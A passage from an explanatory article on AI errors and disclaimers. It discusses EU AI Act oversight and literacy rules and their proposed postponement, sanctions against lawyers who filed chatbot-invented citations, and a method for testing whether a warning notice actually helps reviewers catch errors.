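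The Act has stricter rules for identifying people by their faces. Under Article 14(5), nobody may act on an identification from a remote biometric system unless at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. The requirement to verify separately matters, since each of the Alabama motions carried four lawyers' names and none of the four had looked up the invented citations. EU or national law can exempt police from the two-person rule where it would be disproportionate. But when police search recorded footage, Article 26 prohibits them from making a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on the system's output. This resembles Detroit's rule, although Article 26 doesn't specifically exclude a lineup that follows a match.

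Article 4, as adopted in 2024, requires providers and organisations using AI to ensure, "to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff. Sullivan & Cromwell's training modules would probably have satisfied it. Article 50's transparency rules include a duty to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, but this does not tell them when the system is wrong.

The EU AI Act originally applied Article 4 from 2 February 2025 and most of the high-risk rules, including Article 14, from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules in its Digital Omnibus amendments. They would apply by 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment and policing, and by 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The proposal would also remove companies' AI literacy duty and instead require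 governments and the Commission to encourage literacy. Organisations therefore need to check the amended text before relying on the 2024 dates.

### Keeping disclaimers without relying on them

Disclaimers are worth keeping even if they prevent few errors. People are entitled to know that a product makes mistakes before they use it for something important, just as they are with a medicine's side effects. It would also be unfair to punish a lawyer for trusting a chatbot if nobody had ever said that chatbots invent cases. In 2023, two New York lawyers were among the first to face this problem publicly, after they filed at least six cases invented by ChatGPT in *Mata v. Avianca*. According to Charlotin's entry on the case, even then the judge objected most to their standing by the fake cases after others had questioned them. A disclaimer may still tell new users something they didn't know, and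 displaying one costs a company almost nothing.

A manager who believes that a disclaimer makes staff careful may not pay for a second reader or for software that checks citations automatically. Free Law Project, where Hicks works, builds free tools for checking AI's legal work against real court records. Unlike another warning, these tools make checking easier. A disclaimer can also shift blame to the person least able to prevent the error. Blaming the user may be fair to a law firm partner, who has databases and a duty to the court, but it would be much less fair to a bereaved customer booking a flight.

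A disclaimer also does harm if it causes underreliance, for example when a patient ignores a chatbot's correct advice to go to hospital. Records of lawsuits and sanctions rarely include this kind of harm.

An organisation can keep the notice and still plan as if it has no effect. If an AI tool makes errors in 2% of 10,000 documents, the safety plan should assume that 200 errors will reach the reader, minus only those that other checks have been shown to catch. Before counting on the notice to lower that number, the organisation can test it by planting a few known errors among ordinary documents, showing the notice to a random half of its reviewers, and comparing how many errors each half catches and how many correct passages each half changes.
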